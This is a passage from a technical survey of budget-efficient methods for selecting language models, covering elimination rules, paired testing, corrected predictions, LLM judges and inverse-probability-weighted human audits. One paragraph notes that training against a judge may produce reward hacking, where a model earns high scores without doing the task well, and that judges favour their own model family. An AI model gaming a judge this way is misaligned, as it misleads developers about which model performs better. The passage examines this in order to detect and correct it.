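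With three or more candidates, Imbens, Qin and Wager (2025), in *Admissibility of Completely Randomized Trials*, found simple elimination rules that beat the equal split on every problem with a single best candidate, provided the scores are normal with equal variances. One kind tests all the candidates equally in a first batch, drops the worst ones, and divides the remaining trials equally among the m survivors. It then chooses the winner on all the data. The exponent is better than the equal split's on every problem if the first batch takes more than

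1/2 + 1/(2m)

of the budget. To drop only the worst of eight candidates, the first batch needs just over 57% of the trials. Each survivor then gets about 530 trials in total instead of 500, which lowers the chance of confusing A with B only from 15.3% to 14.6%. To keep just two candidates, the first batch needs just over 75%. The finalists then get about 875 trials each, and the total chance of missing A falls from 18% to about 11%. That is nearly as good as Successive Rejects, and the developer has to look at the results only once before the end.

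Successive Rejects does not meet the condition because its first phase is too short. If all seven rivals were equally far behind the best candidate, Successive Rejects would need about 27% more trials than the equal split to reach the same exponent. Khair and Komiyama's schedule drops candidates even earlier and would need about 2.7 times as many. Wang, Ariu and Proutiere calculate that Successive Rejects needs about 1% more trials than the equal split for three pass/fail candidates with pass rates of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3. A developer who suspects all the candidates are close together can limit this risk with a long first batch.

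Imbens and colleagues also tested a two-batch elimination rule on simulated data that were far from normally distributed. They based the simulation on a fundraising experiment with four versions of an appeal, in which 98% of people gave nothing. In small samples, the elimination rule and the equal split did about equally well, and both often chose the wrong version. As the sample grew, the elimination rule's error fell faster.

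### What the exponents mean at 4,000 trials

An exponent describes how fast the error eventually falls, but it can be a very misleading guide to the error at a particular budget. With 4,000 trials split equally, exp(−n × exponent) gives a 59% chance of confusing A with B, while the actual chance is 15%. Exponents can also rank two splits in the wrong order at a given budget.

The oracle's split is an example. By the normal approximation, with 12 trials H has about a 4% chance of looking better than A, and every other rival has a 3% to 4% chance. These chances would be negligible at a huge budget, but here they add up, and the oracle's split misses A about 22% of the time, compared with 18% for the equal split. Its mistakes are also worse, because it sometimes leads to adopting G or H. Its expected simple regret is about 0.03, five times that of the equal split. The oracle's split overtakes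 the equal split only at around 5,000 trials, and at 8,000 it misses A 4% of the time, compared with 8% for the equal split.

A fixed split designed for 4,000 trials would give the weaker candidates more. One such split would give A 1,450 trials, B 1,220, C 630, D and E 220 each, and the last three candidates 260 together. It would miss A between 6% and 7% of the time. Khair and Komiyama's schedule misses A about 7% of the time without knowing the pass rates. On this problem and at this budget, a good elimination rule is therefore almost as accurate as a fixed split designed with the pass rates known.

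The problems in the impossibility proofs are also very different from the ones a developer is likely to face. Goldberger's factor of 1.67 holds in the limit as the gaps become more and more unequal. For pass/fail scores, all the gaps must fit into a narrow range of pass rates. Even a mild version for eight candidates, with each step ten times the last, includes a variant whose top two pass rates differ by about five billionths. Separating them would take more than 10¹⁶ trials.

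Balsubramani (2026), in *Instance-dependent sequential limits as an exact information ledger*, compared asymptotic limits with the results of actual runs on published data. For rules designed to earn reward, the asymptotic limit demanded more exploration than the best rules needed at any budget tested. The same work includes a bound that holds at every budget. For any two problems with different best candidates, the two error probabilities under any rule add up to at least

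1 − √(1 − ρ²),

where ρ measures how much the possible results of the whole experiment overlap between the two problems. It is 1 if the results can't distinguish them and 0 if they always can.

This bound applies to the original problem paired with a copy in which A and B have swapped pass rates. Each trial of A or B multiplies ρ by about 0.9995, and trials of the other candidates leave it unchanged. After 4,000 trials ρ is at least 0.124, so every rule makes the wrong choice at least 0.4% of the time in one of the two problems. A direct calculation with the normal approximation gives a higher floor of about 2%. This is how often a developer would choose wrongly after giving A and B 2,000 trials each, even if they knew all eight pass rates and were unsure only which of A and B had which. The best elimination rules miss A 7–8% of the time, so a better allocation could remove at most five or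 six percentage points. Getting below 2% with 4,000 trials would require each trial to provide more information about the difference between A and B.

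## Saving trials by testing language models on the same items

Even a developer who used all 4,000 trials on A and B would pick the worse one about 2% of the time if each candidate answered its own random items. If both answer the same items, which statisticians call a paired comparison, each trial gives more information about the difference between them. This works well for language models because they tend to get the same items wrong, and several recent methods use this similarity to save trials.

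### How pairing cancels shared difficulty

When A and B answer different items, one of them may get an easier set by luck. When they answer the same items, that luck is the same for both and cancels from the difference between their pass rates. The variance of the difference is

(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2ρ × σ(A) × σ(B)) / m,

where σ(A)² and σ(B)² are the variances of a single score (0.21 and 0.22), m is the number of items each candidate answers, and ρ is the correlation between the two candidates' scores across items. With separate random items, ρ is zero. A correlation of 0.6 lowers the numerator from 0.431 to 0.173, which has the same effect as giving each candidate 2.5 times as many trials.

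| Correlation between A and B | Chance of confusing them, 500 items each | 900 items each | 2,000 items each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (separate items) | 15% | 8.5% | 2% |
| 0.3 | 11% | 5% | 0.7% |
| 0.6 | 5% | 1.5% | 0.06% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 0.1% | almost 0 |

At a correlation of 0.6, A and B get the same result on about 413 of 500 shared items. Of the other 87, A alone passes about 51 and B alone about 36, so A's expected lead is 15 items. If their results were unrelated, the expected lead would still be 15, but the noise would come from about 216 disagreements instead of 87.

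Pairing helps more than elimination in this example. An equal split on 500 shared items picks the wrong one of A and B 5% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the final round of Successive Rejects on separate items. Pairing also works without checking results partway through, as long as every candidate is tested on the same items.

The benefit depends on how correlated the candidates' results are. Two checkpoints from one training run probably agree more often than two models from different companies, and a high temperature lowers the correlation by adding randomness to each answer. For pass rates of 0.70 and 0.67, the correlation can be at most 0.93, which happens when A passes every item that B passes. The developer can estimate the correlation from the first few hundred shared items.

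Shared items also change the calculation for recipes. The earlier variance formula assumed that every training run gets fresh items. If all five runs of a recipe use the same 500 items, the runs share the luck of that test set, and averaging over runs doesn't remove it. Suppose the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.02 and any two runs' scores have a correlation of 0.6. With fresh items for every run, five runs per recipe give a 5% chance of confusing A with B. If A's runs share one test set and B's runs share a different one, the chance rises to about 14%. If all ten runs use the same test set, it falls to about 2.4%. (Runs of one recipe may resemble each other more than runs of different recipes do, in which case some of the shared luck remains.)

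### Successive Rejects on shared items

*Cutting LLM Evaluation Costs with SySRs* (2026) adds pairing to Successive Rejects. Its rule, Synchronized Successive Rejects (SySRs), tests all the surviving candidates on the same items. In the running example, the phases would keep their lengths, and both finalists would answer the same 900 items in total. If A's scores have a 0.6 correlation with each close rival's scores, the total chance of missing A falls from 10% to about 1.6%. Pairing without elimination would reduce it only to about 5.5%.

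SySRs has no settings to tune, and its guarantee improves as the candidates become more similar. Across 15 standard benchmarks, it had a lower average error rate than every other method compared and needed the smallest worst-case budget to find the best model reliably. It can cut the budget needed to find the best model by a factor of three. Pairing alone would save that much if the models' scores had a correlation of about two thirds.

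Pairing works well with elimination rules because all the surviving candidates have had the same number of trials. UCB-E picks one candidate at a time and gives some many more trials than others, so the leader's rivals have not been tested on most of the leader's items. Methods based on UCB-E instead use the similarity between models to predict the missing scores.

### What a replayed benchmark measures

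Researchers usually test these methods by replay. They start from a complete table of every candidate's score on every item, and reveal a score only when the method selects that candidate and item. They then check whether the method finds the candidate with the highest average in the full table. Replay lets them repeat an experiment hundreds of times without calling a model.

In such an experiment, a candidate's true mean is its average over a fixed list of N items. Each item has one stored score, so nothing is gained by drawing it twice, and the methods sample without replacement. After m items, the variance of a candidate's observed mean is about

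(σ²/m) × (1 − m/N).

The second factor shrinks as the candidate answers more of the items, and the variance is zero at m = N. A developer who has tested every candidate on every item therefore knows their ranking on the benchmark exactly.

With a 500-item benchmark, 4,000 trials are just enough to test all eight candidates on every item. The winner on that benchmark is then certain, but the 500 items are only a sample of the tasks that users will bring. At a correlation of 0.6, there is a 5% chance that B has the higher average on the full benchmark even though A is better on tasks in general. A replay experiment would then count returning B as a success.

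The following experiments therefore measure how many trials can be saved in recovering a benchmark's own ranking. These savings apply directly when the developer wants the winner on a fixed list of items, such as a leaderboard or a contractual acceptance test. A developer choosing a policy for new tasks should probably use the saved trials on additional items. A replay also treats every stored score as correct, which may not be true (see the next section).

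### Predicting the missing scores

Zhou, Belardi and colleagues (2025), in *On Speeding Up Language Model Evaluation*, tested two methods on six tables of scores for 103 to 205 candidates on 784 to 1,546 items. The candidates were models, prompts for a single model, or models with different sampling settings. Filling the table for one set of about 150 models cost almost $800 in inference and judging, and testing 205 prompts on 784 mathematics problems took 78 GPU-hours.

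The first method uses UCB-E to choose a candidate for each trial and tests it on a random item that it has not yet answered. The second, UCB-E-LRF, adds low-rank factorisation, which describes each candidate and each item with a few numbers and multiplies them to predict a score. In the simplest case, rank one, each candidate has one ability number and each item has one easiness number. If a table of eight candidates and 500 items followed this pattern exactly, 507 well-chosen scores would be enough to fill in all 4,000 entries.

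UCB-E-LRF works as follows:

1. It tests randomly chosen pairs of candidates and items as a warm-up, since the factorisation needs some data.
2. It fits several factorisations, each with a different random part of the scores left out. Where their predictions disagree, it treats the score as uncertain.
3. It estimates each candidate's mean from the observed scores and the predictions for the unanswered items, and adds a bonus for uncertainty.
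4. It takes the candidate with the highest total, tests it on the item with the most uncertain prediction, and refits.

Zhou and colleagues compared both methods with non-adaptive baselines over 50 random seeds. They counted a choice as correct if it belonged to a group of candidates they treated as equally good, because a small lead on a limited benchmark may be due to chance. Their methods found a top candidate with 5–15% of the usual resources, whereas an even split needed at least 90% of the table on some datasets.

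UCB-E worked better on the easier tables and UCB-E-LRF on the harder ones, where the best candidates were close together. The difficulty H1, calculated without the best candidate's own term, ranged from 966 to 107,445. It is 1,797 in the running example, so choosing among A to H would be one of the easier problems. The factorisation also adds computing time. In one comparison, the overhead was 142.6 seconds for UCB-E-LRF and 2.4 seconds for UCB-E, a difference that hardly matters if the model calls take hours.

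The weakness of UCB-E-LRF is that it treats predictions as real scores. Suppose B has passed 134 of its first 200 items and would pass 536 of the remaining 800, for a true mean of 0.67. If the factorisation predicts 576 passes on those 800 items, B's estimated mean is 0.71, higher than A's true mean of 0.70. This error shrinks only as B answers more items or the predictions improve, and it doesn't average out as the developer tests other candidates.

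### Correcting wrong predictions

PULSE, the method that Tolochinsky and colleagues proposed in May 2026, uses predictions without inheriting their bias. It also builds on UCB-E. Each time it tests a candidate on a random new item, it computes

estimate = (1/N) × [passes so far + λ × predicted passes on the u unanswered items + u × (new score − λ × its prediction)].

The last term is the correction. For B, with λ = 1, the new score averages 0.67 and its prediction averages 0.72. Multiplying the difference of −0.05 by the 800 unanswered items removes 40 predicted passes on average and brings the estimate back to 0.67. The estimate is correct on average even when the predictions are poor, provided that the method picks the new item at random and fixes the prediction before seeing the score. A single correction is very noisy, so PULSE averages the estimates from all the steps at which it tested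 the candidate.

The weight λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much the predictions count. It should be close to zero when the predictions are poor, because they would add noise even though the correction removes their bias. With the best λ, the variance is at most (1 − ρ²) times that of the plain average, where ρ is now the correlation between predicted and actual scores on the unanswered items. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the variance by at least 36%, and a correlation of 0.8 by at least 64%. The best λ depends on scores not yet observed, so PULSE estimates it from earlier scores.

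Tolochinsky and colleagues used stored scores from about 4,400 models on 21,500 questions, arranged into two benchmarks. They calculated the numbers that describe each question from the scores of the older half of the models, and used the newer half as candidates. This matches how a developer would use the method, since scores for older models are often available. From these candidates, they formed sets of 1,000 strong models in which the best scored about 0.01, 0.02 or 0.03 higher than the second best. They ran each experiment 500 times.

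PULSE needed up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E, which uses no predictions, to find the best model 95% of the time. A third version, which used the predictions without the correction, did worse than both throughout.

Differences in method and scoring could explain why that result seems to conflict with the success of UCB-E-LRF on hard tables. The uncorrected version picked items at random, rather than by uncertainty as UCB-E-LRF does, and used question descriptions learned from older models. The experiment also counted only the single best model as correct, while Zhou and colleagues accepted near ties, which makes a small bias less harmful. The correction requires little extra computation, so there is little reason to omit it.

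All three methods in the PULSE experiments use UCB-E's selection rule. The experiments show that corrected predictions improve UCB-E, but the main gap in the evidence is that they don't test whether PULSE beats an elimination rule on shared items. PULSE also uses UCB-E's exploration constant, and its guarantee requires that constant to stay below a limit that depends on H1, which is unknown.

### Different prices and a stopping rule

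Prices can differ by far more than the factor of four considered earlier. In the price list that Xie and colleagues used for one benchmark, running an item costs about 340 times as much with Claude 3 Opus as with a typical 7-billion-parameter model. Their method, GittinsEval, uses the Gittins index described earlier to choose which configuration to test on the next small batch of items.

GittinsEval keeps a normal distribution for each configuration's average over the whole benchmark. When u of the N items are unanswered, the variance of that distribution is

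(u² × v + u × τ²) / N²,

where v is the remaining uncertainty about the configuration's general pass rate and τ² is the noise of a single score. Both parts vanish when u reaches zero, so the method takes the finite benchmark into account.

The method can recommend a configuration at any time. It picks the one with the highest estimated mean minus one standard deviation, to avoid recommending a configuration that looks good after only a few items. In one illustrative run with a general-purpose prior, subtracting the standard deviation reduced changes in the recommendation from 139 to 38 and average regret from 0.048 to 0.029. With a prior based on the benchmark's actual difficulty, the subtraction had almost no effect on regret.

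Under GittinsEval, testing should stop when the configuration with the highest index has answered every item. At that point, testing any other configuration further is worth less, after accounting for the trials it would use, than adopting this one. The rule depends on how much expected accuracy gain is required per trial. Xie and colleagues set this at 0.0001 when all trials cost the same, so 100 trials must be expected to raise accuracy by one percentage point. 4,000 trials would then have to raise it by 40 percentage points, which is far too strict for many developers. A developer who will run a million tasks, and values one more pass as much as one trial, should set the requirement at 0.000001 and would test for much longer.

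This way of allocating trials and stopping is provably optimal on average if the scores are normally distributed, the configurations are independent, and the developer may adopt only a configuration that has answered every item.

The experiments replayed three of the tables from Zhou and colleagues, with 103 to 152 candidates each, and 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each subject had 1,500 candidates, which combined 15 models with 100 prompt templates. GittinsEval usually signalled a stop at 1–10% of the cost of full testing. For the table of 122 configurations and 1,000 mathematics problems, it often found a near-best configuration at 1–2% of that cost. If every trial costs the same, this is about 1,200 to 2,400 trials, or 10 to 20 per configuration.

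Xie and colleagues made two of the choices behind these results using the test benchmarks themselves. They set the price that the method assigns to each trial after comparing three values on those benchmarks, and the stronger version of GittinsEval took its prior from the benchmarks' average scores. They call this prior retrospective and note that a real user would need another source for it. The version with a general-purpose prior remained competitive, but Thompson sampling sometimes beat it on easy subjects when both used the same kind of recommendation rule.

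GittinsEval estimates each configuration's performance separately. A variant models the correlation between configurations, so results for one also update the estimates for others. This helped on MMLU subjects with few items but slowed progress on some of the other tables. Using the similarity between models therefore may not save trials when a method has to assume what form that similarity takes. Pairing needs no such assumption because it uses only the scores of candidates that have answered the same items.

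### How the methods compare

| Method | How it uses similarity between candidates | What it needs in advance | Compared with | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SySRs | Same items for all survivors | A budget | Other selection methods, 15 benchmarks | Cost cut by up to a factor of three |
| UCB-E-LRF | Predicted scores, uncorrected | Several settings and a warm-up | UCB-E and non-adaptive baselines, 6 tables | Top candidate found with 5–15% of the usual resources |
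| PULSE | Predicted scores, corrected | Exploration constant, scores of older models | UCB-E, with and without uncorrected predictions, 2 benchmarks | Up to 46% fewer calls than UCB-E |
| GittinsEval | Not at all in its standard form | Prior, price of a trial | Seven methods, including UCB-E, UCB-E-LRF and SySRs | Often near-zero regret at 1–2% of full cost |

The savings in the last column aren't comparable across methods, because their baselines and definitions of success differ. Only Xie and colleagues ran several of the methods on the same tables. On the three tables with fewer candidates, GittinsEval generally matched or beat UCB-E, UCB-E-LRF and SySRs at low budgets. Its advantage was larger on MMLU, which had 1,500 candidates per subject. Two Bayesian optimisation methods, which model how a configuration's settings affect its score, sometimes had lower regret on subjects with few items.

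This comparison favours GittinsEval in some respects. It measures regret at very small budgets. UCB-E-LRF used about 5% of the table for its random warm-up, so it had barely begun to adapt when GittinsEval was already close to its final answer. Successive Rejects, the basis of SySRs, sets its phase lengths for one final budget and isn't designed to give good early recommendations. In its own tests, SySRs also did best on error rate, which penalises choosing a nearly best option as heavily as choosing a bad one.

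For eight candidates at similar prices and a budget of 4,000, SySRs looks like the best choice because it needs no tuning and pairing alone removes most of the errors. GittinsEval is better suited to hundreds of configurations with very different prices. PULSE makes sense when the developer already has many older models' scores on the same benchmark. The evidence for all three comes mostly from stored answers by models that are weak by late-2026 standards, such as LLaMA-2-7B and even GPT-2. Correlations and gaps among current models may differ.

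### Choosing which items to label

So far the main expense has been running the candidates, but labels can cost much more when, for example, a specialist has to write the correct response to each medical question. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a method called Select-LLM. Every candidate answers every item, and the method selects which items the expert should label.

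An item on which all the plausible winners give the same answer can't help to choose between them. Select-LLM therefore keeps a probability p of being the best for each candidate and labels the item with the lowest value of

Σ p(j) × p(k) × similarity between the answers of j and k,

summed over all pairs of candidates, including each candidate with itself. Suppose three candidates have probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. If only the third candidate disagrees on an item, the sum is 0.82. If only the second disagrees, it is 0.52, so the method labels that item first. After each label, it raises the probabilities of the candidates whose answers were closest to the correct one.

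This can save so much because A and B are tested on the same items. In the earlier example, both pass about 299 of the 500 items. If each item has one correct answer, they give identical answers on those items, so the expert can skip them without changing the difference between A and B. Only the 87 items that exactly one of them passes affect the comparison.

Durmazkeser and colleagues replayed stored answers from 156 models on 23 datasets, including mathematics, translation and summarisation. For each dataset, they drew 1,000 random sets of 200 to 1,000 items. They compared Select-LLM with random labelling and four methods adapted from other settings. Select-LLM needed fewer labels than the strongest of these on every dataset, by up to 81.8% for finding the best model and up to 84.78% for finding a near-best one. The savings are only in labels, because the method still has to run every candidate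 on every item.

With more than two candidates, labelling only the contested items can distort the ranking. Items that separate the two current leaders may favour one of them over a third candidate that would do better on the full list. In the experiments, the winner was the candidate with the highest average on the labelled items, with no correction for how the method had picked those items. Select-LLM still did well, but its averages don't estimate the candidates' pass rates.

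*Which LLM to pick?* (Turrin, Okanovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that does include a correction. Items arrive one at a time, as they would from live users, so the method must decide at once whether to ask for a label. It asks with probability q, which is higher when the candidates disagree and the best one is still uncertain. The correction divides each labelled loss by q, so an item with a 10% chance of being labelled counts ten times if it is. On 10 datasets with over 130 models, the method needed up to 71.67% fewer labels than competing approaches.

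## When the scores come from another model

The methods so far assume that every grade is correct. For open-ended tasks, the grader is often a judge, a language model that scores the candidate's output. Judges make many more trials affordable. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives example prices of one cent for a judge's score and 20 cents for a human review. But a judge's mistakes can change which candidate looks best.

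### Noise averages out, bias does not

Judge noise is random error that averages out over many scores, and judge bias is the error that remains. Suppose a judge disagrees with a careful human on 10% of each candidate's answers. If these mistakes are random, they pull both measured pass rates towards one half, from 70% to 66% for A and from 67% to 63.6% for B. The gap shrinks from 0.03 to 0.024, but A still leads, and its lead will be clear after enough trials.

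Now suppose the mistakes are systematic. The judge wrongly passes 5% of A's answers and wrongly fails another 5%, so A's pass rate stays at 0.70. It wrongly passes 7% of B's answers and wrongly fails 3%, which raises B's pass rate from 0.67 to 0.71.

| Grader | Chance of choosing A over B, 900 trials each | 9,000 trials each |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human | 91% | almost 100% |
| Judge with random mistakes | 86% | almost 100% |
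| Judge that over-scores B by 0.04 | 32% | 7% |

With the biased judge, more trials make the wrong choice more likely. Checking how often the judge agrees with humans would not reveal the problem, because the judge agrees with them 90% of the time on both candidates.

If the judge over-scored A by 0.04 as well, the gap would still be 0.03 and the bias would not affect the choice, unless the developer also required a minimum pass rate. Bias affects the comparison only when it differs between candidates. A difference that favors B but is smaller than the true gap makes the choice harder. If the judge over-scored only B, and by 0.02, the apparent gap would be 0.01, and it would take about nine times as many trials to separate the two. Once the difference exceeds the gap, more precise methods choose A less often. With the 0.04 bias, testing A and B on the same 900 items, at a correlation of 0.6,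 would lower the chance of choosing A from 32% to 23%, because A can now score higher only by chance and pairing reduces the random variation.

### Scoring the same answer more than once

A developer can reduce judge noise by scoring each answer several times. With 900 answers per candidate and random mistakes on 10% of scores, taking the majority of three scores per answer lowers the chance of confusing A with B from 14% to 10%. But using the same 2,700 scores per candidate on 2,700 different answers would lower it to 3%. Repeated scoring makes sense mainly when generating an answer costs much more than judging it, or when the developer has run out of items.

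Saha, Wagde and Kveton (2026), in *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget*, study how to divide a fixed number of repeated scores among answers when scores vary much more for some answers than for others. Their rule starts with a few scores for every answer, then always re-scores the answer with the highest ratio of estimated variance to number of scores so far. They tested it on 1,000 answers with two small judges and four attributes, such as correctness and helpfulness, and measured the largest error on any answer. In four of the eight combinations of judge and attribute, the rule's error after 50,000 scores was no higher than that of an even split after 100,000. The saving was smaller in the other four. The rule has a setting that needs tuning, and with a poor value it was hardly better than the even split.

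This rule is designed to score each answer accurately, and it divides the scores among answers in proportion to each answer's variance. To compare candidates, the developer needs only each candidate's average, and it is then best to divide the scores in proportion to the standard deviation, which spreads them more evenly.

Lee, Kim and colleagues, in *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget*, extend the problem to several judges with different prices and noise levels. They weight each judge's score by the inverse of its variance, and prove that their rule does nearly as well as one that knows the variances in advance. Neither method addresses bias. Saha and colleagues assume that a judge's errors average zero on every answer, and weighting by variance would give the most influence to a judge that makes the same mistake every time.

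### Biases that differ between candidates

Length bias is the easiest to measure. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built sets of 30 answers from true and false statements, then added authoritative-sounding but empty phrases to about half of them, regardless of quality. Fifteen judges compared the answers in pairs. According to the fitted model, ignoring the order of presentation, Llama-3.1-8B would choose the more elaborate of two equally good answers about 86% of the time, GPT-4o-mini 73% and Claude Opus 4.8 51%. Claude Haiku 4.5, at 38%, leaned towards plain answers. In a separate test on pairs with equal content, GPT-4o-mini chose the elaborated answer every time, and also always chose the answer with markdown formatting. It penalised obvious filler, so it seems to reward the appearance of substance rather than length itself.

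This bias changed the rankings. When Xu and colleagues ranked answers by their number of wins under Llama-3.1-8B, the ranking's top five included only half of the true top five, and more comparisons did not help. With most of the stronger judges, it included all five, though Xu and colleagues tested some of these judges on only one or two sets of answers.

A judge may also favour text from its own model family. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024, cited by Ao and colleagues) found that language models recognise and favour their own output. If B belongs to the judge's family and A does not, this bias raises only B's score. Using several judges from different companies may help, but Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* that different language models often make highly correlated errors.

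When choosing a training recipe, the most serious risk is probably that the judge is too lenient towards a model trained against it. RL on a judge's scores reinforces whatever raises them, including answers that the judge wrongly passes. Gao and colleagues warn that using judges this way may encourage reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward without doing the task well. Candidates will usually differ in how much they benefit from this leniency. A later checkpoint has trained against the judge for longer than an earlier one, so its lead may partly reflect a larger bias. A developer should at least use a different judge for the final comparison than for training, although correlated errors between the judges limit how much this helps.

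Detecting a difference in the judge's bias between candidates takes many human audits. If the judge is wrong on 10% of answers, each candidate needs about 500 audits before a difference of 0.04 is twice its standard error.

### What judge scores alone cannot show

Ao and colleagues proved that without audits, no rule can guarantee finding the best candidate when the judge's bias may differ between candidates. Suppose the judge gives each of two candidates a score of 1 half the time and a score of 0 otherwise. In one case, the first candidate's answers are actually worth 1.0 when the judge gives a 1 and 0.2 when it gives a 0, for a mean of 0.6. The second candidate's are worth 0.8 and 0, for a mean of 0.4. In another case, the two candidates swap these values. The judge's scores have the same distribution in both cases, so any rule picks the wrong candidate at least half the time in one of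 them, however many scores it collects. In a simulation by Ao and colleagues where bias differed between candidates, judge scores alone never identified the best one.

A common response is to estimate the bias statistically and subtract it. For pairwise verdicts, the usual model is

log-odds that the judge prefers answer i to answer j = q(i) − q(j) + c × (x(i) − x(j)) + order effect,

where q is an answer's true quality, x is 1 if it is elaborate and 0 if not, and c is the judge's taste for elaboration. Xu and colleagues show that verdicts can't determine c. If every elaborate answer's quality rises by 0.5 and c falls by 0.5, the model predicts exactly the same verdicts. In 48 sets of real verdicts, changing c had no effect on how well the model could fit the data, even when there were 26 times as many comparisons.

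Any corrected score therefore depends on an assumption about c, usually that quality and elaboration are unrelated. When Xu and colleagues made this true by design, the correction raised the share of the top five found by Llama-3.1-8B from 50% to 82%. On real summaries, where humans also gave longer texts higher scores, the correction removed actual differences in quality from the scores and lowered the share of top summaries found from 52% to 43%.

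Xu and colleagues propose two ways to get the missing information. In one, the developer shows the judge the same content in a plain and an elaborate version, so that a preference between them can only come from the judge's taste or the order of presentation. With 40 pieces of content in two versions each, the verdicts determined c closely. This works for length and formatting, but it is harder to see how to produce two versions of an answer that differ only in whether a model from the judge's own family wrote it.

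The developer can also obtain a few trusted labels, and apply the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well as the uncorrected one does. With ten or more labels, no harmful correction passed this test in the experiments, though the data are consistent with a pass rate of up to 6%. But with 40 labels, only 59% of helpful corrections passed.

The developer can measure the effect of presentation order without trusted labels by showing the judge each pair in both orders. This is worth doing even with strong judges. Claude Opus 4.8 had almost no length bias in these tests, but its fitted order effect implies that it would choose the first of two equally good answers about 80% of the time.

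### Auditing some of the answers

Human audits can correct a biased judge's scores, but the choice of which answers to audit can introduce a new bias. Suppose the developer has 900 judged answers per candidate and can audit 90 of them. The judge marks 20% of the answers as doubtful, and it misjudges 40% of those but only 2.5% of the rest. The developer might reasonably audit the doubtful answers at a higher rate, say 25% of them and 6.25% of the others, which gives 45 audits in each group.

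| | True pass rate, doubtful answers | True pass rate, other answers | Overall | Plain average of the audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.775 | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| B | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

The plain average puts B ahead because B does better on doubtful answers, which make up half of the audits but only a fifth of all answers. More audits at the same rates would not help. Ao and colleagues prove that this can happen in general, with an example in which a candidate with a true mean of 0.5 is ranked above one with 0.625.

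Inverse-probability weighting, which Turrin and colleagues used for their labels, solves this problem by dividing each audit result by the probability of that audit. Each audited doubtful answer then counts four times, and every other audited answer counts 16 times. The 45 doubtful audits now represent 180 answers and the other 45 represent 720, which are the correct totals, and the averages return to 0.70 and 0.67.

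Ao and colleagues combine this with the judge's scores. For each judged answer, they compute

judge score + (human score − judge score) / audit probability,

leaving out the second part if nobody audited the answer. The average of these values is correct on average whatever the judge's bias, provided that the developer sets each audit probability before seeing the human score, records it, and never sets it to zero. If nobody audits the answers that the judge finds clear, no weighting can recover what the judge gets wrong there.

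The price of the correction is more noise. The variance of one corrected score is

variance of the human score + average of (judge error)² × (1/audit probability − 1).

The table applies this formula to A and B, with the judge that over-scores B by 0.04.

| Data per candidate | Chance of confusing A with B |
|---|---|
| 900 judge scores, no audits | 68% |
| 90 audits of random answers, judge ignored | 33% |
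| 900 judge scores, 90 audits of random answers | 27% |
| 900 judge scores, 90 audits, more of them on doubtful answers | 23% |
| 900 human scores | 8.5% |

If an audit costs as much as 20 judge scores, the 900 scores and 90 audits cost as much as 135 audits. Spending that whole budget on audits would give an error of 30%, so a judge that is right 90% of the time saves less than one might expect. If the judge were wrong about only 2% of answers, 90 random audits would reduce the error to 16%.

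The audit rates of 25% and 6.25% follow a rule that Ao and colleagues derive. The audit probability for each type of answer should be proportional to the square root of the judge's average squared error on that type. The judge makes 16 times as many mistakes on doubtful answers, so those answers should get four times the audit rate.

### When the judge's doubts are a poor guide

In practice, the developer has to learn where the judge goes wrong. Gao and colleagues tested several ways of choosing audits when estimating the average human score for a stream of items. Their own method uses the audits so far to predict how variable the human score is for each new item, and audits the more variable ones more often. In a simulation with three judges, this needed about 10% fewer audits than auditing at random to reach the same precision. Auditing the items on which the judges were undecided did no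 better than random auditing, and auditing those on which the judges disagreed with each other did markedly worse. Judges may disagree because they are noisy rather than because the item is hard to judge, so a developer should check such a rule against past audits before relying on it. (Select-LLM, in the previous section, labels items on which the candidates give different answers, which is a different kind of disagreement.)

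This method is valid even if the judges are inaccurate, because it chooses audits at random with known probabilities. Gao and colleagues tested this by shifting all the judges' scores upwards, making the judges' errors highly correlated, and reversing part of what the judges responded to on about 8% of items. The confidence intervals remained valid each time. Poor judges only make the intervals wider for a given number of audits.

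On human preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers, the method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval width of 0.10, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. The experimenter can check these intervals continually and stop at any time. In the simulation with three judges, where the budget was fixed and the results were checked only at the end, the method's intervals were 4–6% narrower than those of the best alternative. The method estimates one average and doesn't choose between candidates, but a developer could audit and correct each candidate's score in the same way.

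### From fixed confidence to a fixed budget

Ao and colleagues use the corrected averages in a fixed-confidence rule called PP-LUCB. After testing every candidate once, it repeats these steps:

1. It computes a corrected average and a confidence interval for each candidate.
2. It tests the candidate with the highest average and the rival whose interval extends highest.
3. It gets a judge score for both answers, then decides at random whether to audit each one, with a higher probability where the judge seems less reliable.
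4. It stops when the leader's interval lies entirely above all the others.

The rule provably picks a wrong candidate no more often than the error rate set in advance. Simulations in an earlier version of the work used four candidates with pass rates from 0.4 to 0.7 and audits that cost as much as 20 judge scores. Concentrating audits where the judge was unreliable lowered the average total cost from 1,552 to 809, with similar accuracy.

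These costs look too low for the proven guarantee. A total cost of 809 allows at most 809 trials, and with about 10% of them audited, the theorem's intervals would still be wider than the whole scale from 0 to 1. The simulation presumably used narrower intervals. In a four-candidate test in the November 2026 revision, none of 1,000 runs stopped within 2,000 rounds. The revision's formula would require more than 10 million trials each for A and B, given a minimum audit probability of 10% and an error rate of 5%. The intervals are so wide because they allow for the worst case, in which one audit can shift a candidate's total by ten points.

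Some of the other experiments capped the number of trials, which makes them more relevant to a fixed budget. One compared three ways of prioritising support tickets, the best of which led by 0.17. The rule found it in all 40 runs of at most 200 trials, auditing about 10% of the answers. Another compared six models on a set of conversations, and the rule found the best one in only 32% of runs. A third compared six designs for a support queue, and every run used its full 500 trials. The rule chose one of the two best designs 75% of the time when it audited about 6% of answers, and 85% of the time when it audited 50%. At the assumed prices, the higher audit rate costs five times as much.

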